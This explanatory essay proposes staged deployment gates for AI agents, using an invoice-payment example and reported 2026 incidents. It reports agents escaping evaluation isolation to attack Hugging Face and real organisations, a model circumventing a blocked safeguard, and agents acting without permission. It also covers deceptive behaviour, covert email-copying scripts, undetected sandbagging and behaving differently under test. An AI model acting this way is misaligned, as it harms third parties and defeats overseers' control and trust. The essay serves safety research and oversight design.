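| Item | Simulated data | Supervised use | Limited independent action |
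|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Invented invoices, no network, no bank account | Real invoices; the agent drafts payments and a clerk approves each one | Known suppliers only, up to €200 a payment and €2,000 a day; a clerk approves the rest |
| Evidence to enter | Staff have tried and failed to reach real systems from the test computer | The bank rejects any payment without a clerk's approval | The bank rejects test payments above either cap, and staff can stop the agent within five minutes |
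| Monitoring | Complete logs | How often and how quickly clerks reject drafts | Automatic alerts, and a check of every payment the next day |
| Evidence to widen | Fewer than 1% of drafts wrong, and no obedience to instructions hidden in invoices | 3,000 drafts in a row without a serious error; clerks catch 95% of planted errors | Six months without a serious error, then a fresh review for each higher cap |
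| Triggers for withdrawal | Any contact with an outside system | Any attempt to pay without approval | Any payment to an unknown account, or a change of model |

The 3,000 figure comes from the same zero-event calculation as the mileage targets for cars. If the drafts are independent and none of the 3,000 contains a serious error, the company can be 95% confident that serious errors affect no more than about one draft in 1,000. The company has to count errors before the clerks correct them, because a later count would also depend on how many errors the clerks caught.

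The clerks need testing as well. IMDA warns of *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it properly, and suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. A clerk who approves every draft in two seconds adds almost no safety. Planting known errors shows whether the clerks are reading the drafts.

In the third stage, the caps limit the damage even if the earlier evidence was misleading. With a check the next day, the agent could pay out at most about €4,000 before somebody noticed. But if the company ran ten copies, each with its own daily cap, it could lose about €40,000, so the cap should apply to the bank account rather than to each copy.

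### How OpenAI's gates worked in 2026

An OpenAI model designed to work by itself for very long periods went through a similar sequence inside the company. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it did things that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and continued after a safeguard blocked its first attempt. Checking single actions wasn't enough, because each step could look acceptable by itself.

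OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far and can pause it. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

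This is a good example of withdrawal and re-entry, though outsiders can't judge how strict the second gate was. OpenAI published no counts from the replays, and it rated the severity of the actions the safeguards missed itself, judging them all to be low. In one of those actions, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computers, which another reviewer might have taken more seriously.

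OpenAI restricted who could use GPT-6 Astra and for what. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber-security, and restricted the model's network and tool access during testing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

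OpenAI concluded in September that Astra met the threshold. It released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests, gave a small group of testers fuller access, and planned to extend that access to more people working on defence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company monitors all of Astra's tool use for both customers and staff, and now requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff use it.

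Of the five items, the announcements are weakest on the evidence needed to widen access, because OpenAI gave no measurable condition for doing so. The company also has a commercial reason to widen access quickly, because it regards sales of AI for cyber-defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

Choosing which tests an agent must pass before moving to the next stage matters as much as deciding to require them. In one of OpenAI's tests, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, its previous model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs instead of doing its task, while Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers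 in simulation. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so neither gives a rate for ordinary use, but a company that relied on only one of them could have reached the opposite conclusion about which model was safer, depending on the test it chose.

OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model gave up less easily on difficult tasks but sometimes went ahead without asking permission. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety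 evaluations, which the original report didn't name.

The decision shows that a gate can stop a product a company had planned to sell within weeks, but not what standard the product had to meet or whether OpenAI would keep that standard under more pressure from competitors. By December the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay lasted about two months.

### When closed settings were not closed

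Several of the year's worst incidents happened in tests before release, which should have been the safest stage. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that the agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated through channels they had no permission to use. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

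During the two-week pause in training that followed, OpenAI strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the attack. If so, the evaluation had weaker protection than the finished product, even though the agents in it were practising attacks.

At Anthropic, the boundary failed because human configuration errors left a route to the internet open during evaluations. Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. Anthropic later halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

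AISI's incident differed because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer.

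That person refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, the agents never broke out of AISI's sandboxes. They did go outside the intended scope of the task, which nothing in the network enforced. AISI has since begun to add finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. It will also check that each task can be solved as intended, because mistakes in the instructions had made some runs seem impossible to complete within scope.

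Ten runs in 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. The average hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the safeguards were off and the tasks involved hacking. The interval is also too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent, but one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and reused.

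Detection got faster over the summer. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. AISI's agents began acting out of scope on 25 July, and its security team noticed on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got limited internet access through a configuration error. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about another two and a half hours. Most of that delay came from the response, so a trigger for withdrawal should include a deadline for acting on it.

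OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. It then resumed training without giving the models internet access, a narrower operating domain than before.

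### Why car statistics transfer badly

Waymo can count crashes per million miles and compare that rate with human drivers'. A company could similarly count unwanted actions per thousand agent tasks, but the result would be much harder to trust.

Copies of an agent tend to fail together. Even without communicating, they will make the same mistake when they meet the same problem, just as Waymo's cars, which share software, can all misread the same kind of construction zone. By the formula used earlier for correlated forecast errors, if the correlation between runs is just 0.05, 1,000 runs provide only as much information as about 20 independent ones. Unlike Waymo's cars, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also recruited each other.

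Models also change faster than anyone can build up a track record for them. OpenAI released one Astra model in September, rejected its successor the same month and released another by December. An earlier model's record may not apply to its successor, which can be less safe. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was less honest than its predecessor. Safety training may also create new faults. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspects that training models to resist malicious instructions caused this, but isn't sure.

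The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, whereas a car doesn't drive better because it has recognised a test track. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on those. It would fail 0.1% of tests, giving it a 37% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. If it couldn't recognise any of them, that chance would be less than one in 20,000.

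OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it normally does. Evaluations can also overstate the risk from an agent, because one that treats its surroundings as fictional may do things it wouldn't do if it recognised the people involved as real. AISI's evidence is mixed on whether its agents knew the people were real.

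One remedy is to use tests that look like ordinary work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's everyday use of its coding agent, and in these simulations Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The supervised stage of the invoice example is even closer to ordinary work because it uses real invoices.

Finally, few people try to make a Waymo crash, but attackers will search for whatever makes a software agent fail. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. If the attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore needs the further layers of protection it has behind the refusals.

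Companies should therefore rely more on evidence about the boundary and less on the agent's past behaviour. Staff can check whether a bank rejects large payments and how long it takes to stop every copy of the agent, and both results remain valid when the model changes. After its incident, AISI similarly concluded that good containment should hold even if a model tests its limits.

### Is staging too slow or too weak?

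Businesses can reasonably object that staging delays useful work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse. The safeguards can interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, and some long tasks stop. Restrictions on cyber tools also slow down the people who fix security flaws, while attackers may find other tools. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

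But the delays in 2026 were short. Less than a month passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, and the pauses in training lasted days or weeks. A company can also set stricter gates for agents that could do more damage. It needs little evidence to deploy an agent that only reads public documents, and that agent can start work while one that makes payments is still under supervision. Giving trusted defenders access first, as OpenAI did, reduces the harm that delay does to security, though the company still decides who counts as trusted.

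The opposite objection, which is harder to answer, is that a gate at public release comes too late if companies use and test their most capable models internally for months. The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three intrusions and the September escape all happened during training or testing. OpenAI accepts part of this objection, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

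Developers should treat training and internal testing as stages with their own limits and gates. OpenAI's alignment test before internal use is a step in that direction, but the company still sets and grades the test itself. This matters because outside reviewers, METR and the safety group Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

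Regulatory sandboxes don't close the gap either, because companies choose whether to join them and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of incidents in which AI systems subvert safeguards. Regulators could then learn of problems at the internal stages without companies having to publish commercial secrets. They would need to interpret the counts carefully, since a company with better monitoring will find and report more incidents. For example, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it would have had none to tell if it had never looked for that activity.

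### Gates without an agreed date

People can agree on the stages even if they disagree about when machine intelligence will arrive. If one manager at the invoice company expects high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2030 and another expects it in 2070, they can still agree that the agent may pay small invoices by itself after 3,000 drafts without a serious error. They would disagree only about how soon it will meet that condition. A rule that let agents make payments from 2029 would force them to argue about the forecast, and it would be too strict if agents became reliable earlier and too lax if they were still unreliable by then.

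OpenAI defined the Critical level of its cyber thresholds before any model reached it. The company first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February 2026, and placed Astra at Critical in September. Someone who had expected that step to take five years would have been badly wrong about the date, but the same safeguards would still have applied once there was evidence that a model had reached Critical.

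Forecasts remain useful for deciding how early to prepare. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A company whose agents now complete day-long tasks, and which needs a year to build monitoring, should therefore design it for tasks lasting more than a week. Otherwise the monitoring will be out of date by the time it is ready. OpenAI already had this problem by the summer, when the tests it had built for shorter tasks missed what its long-running model would do.
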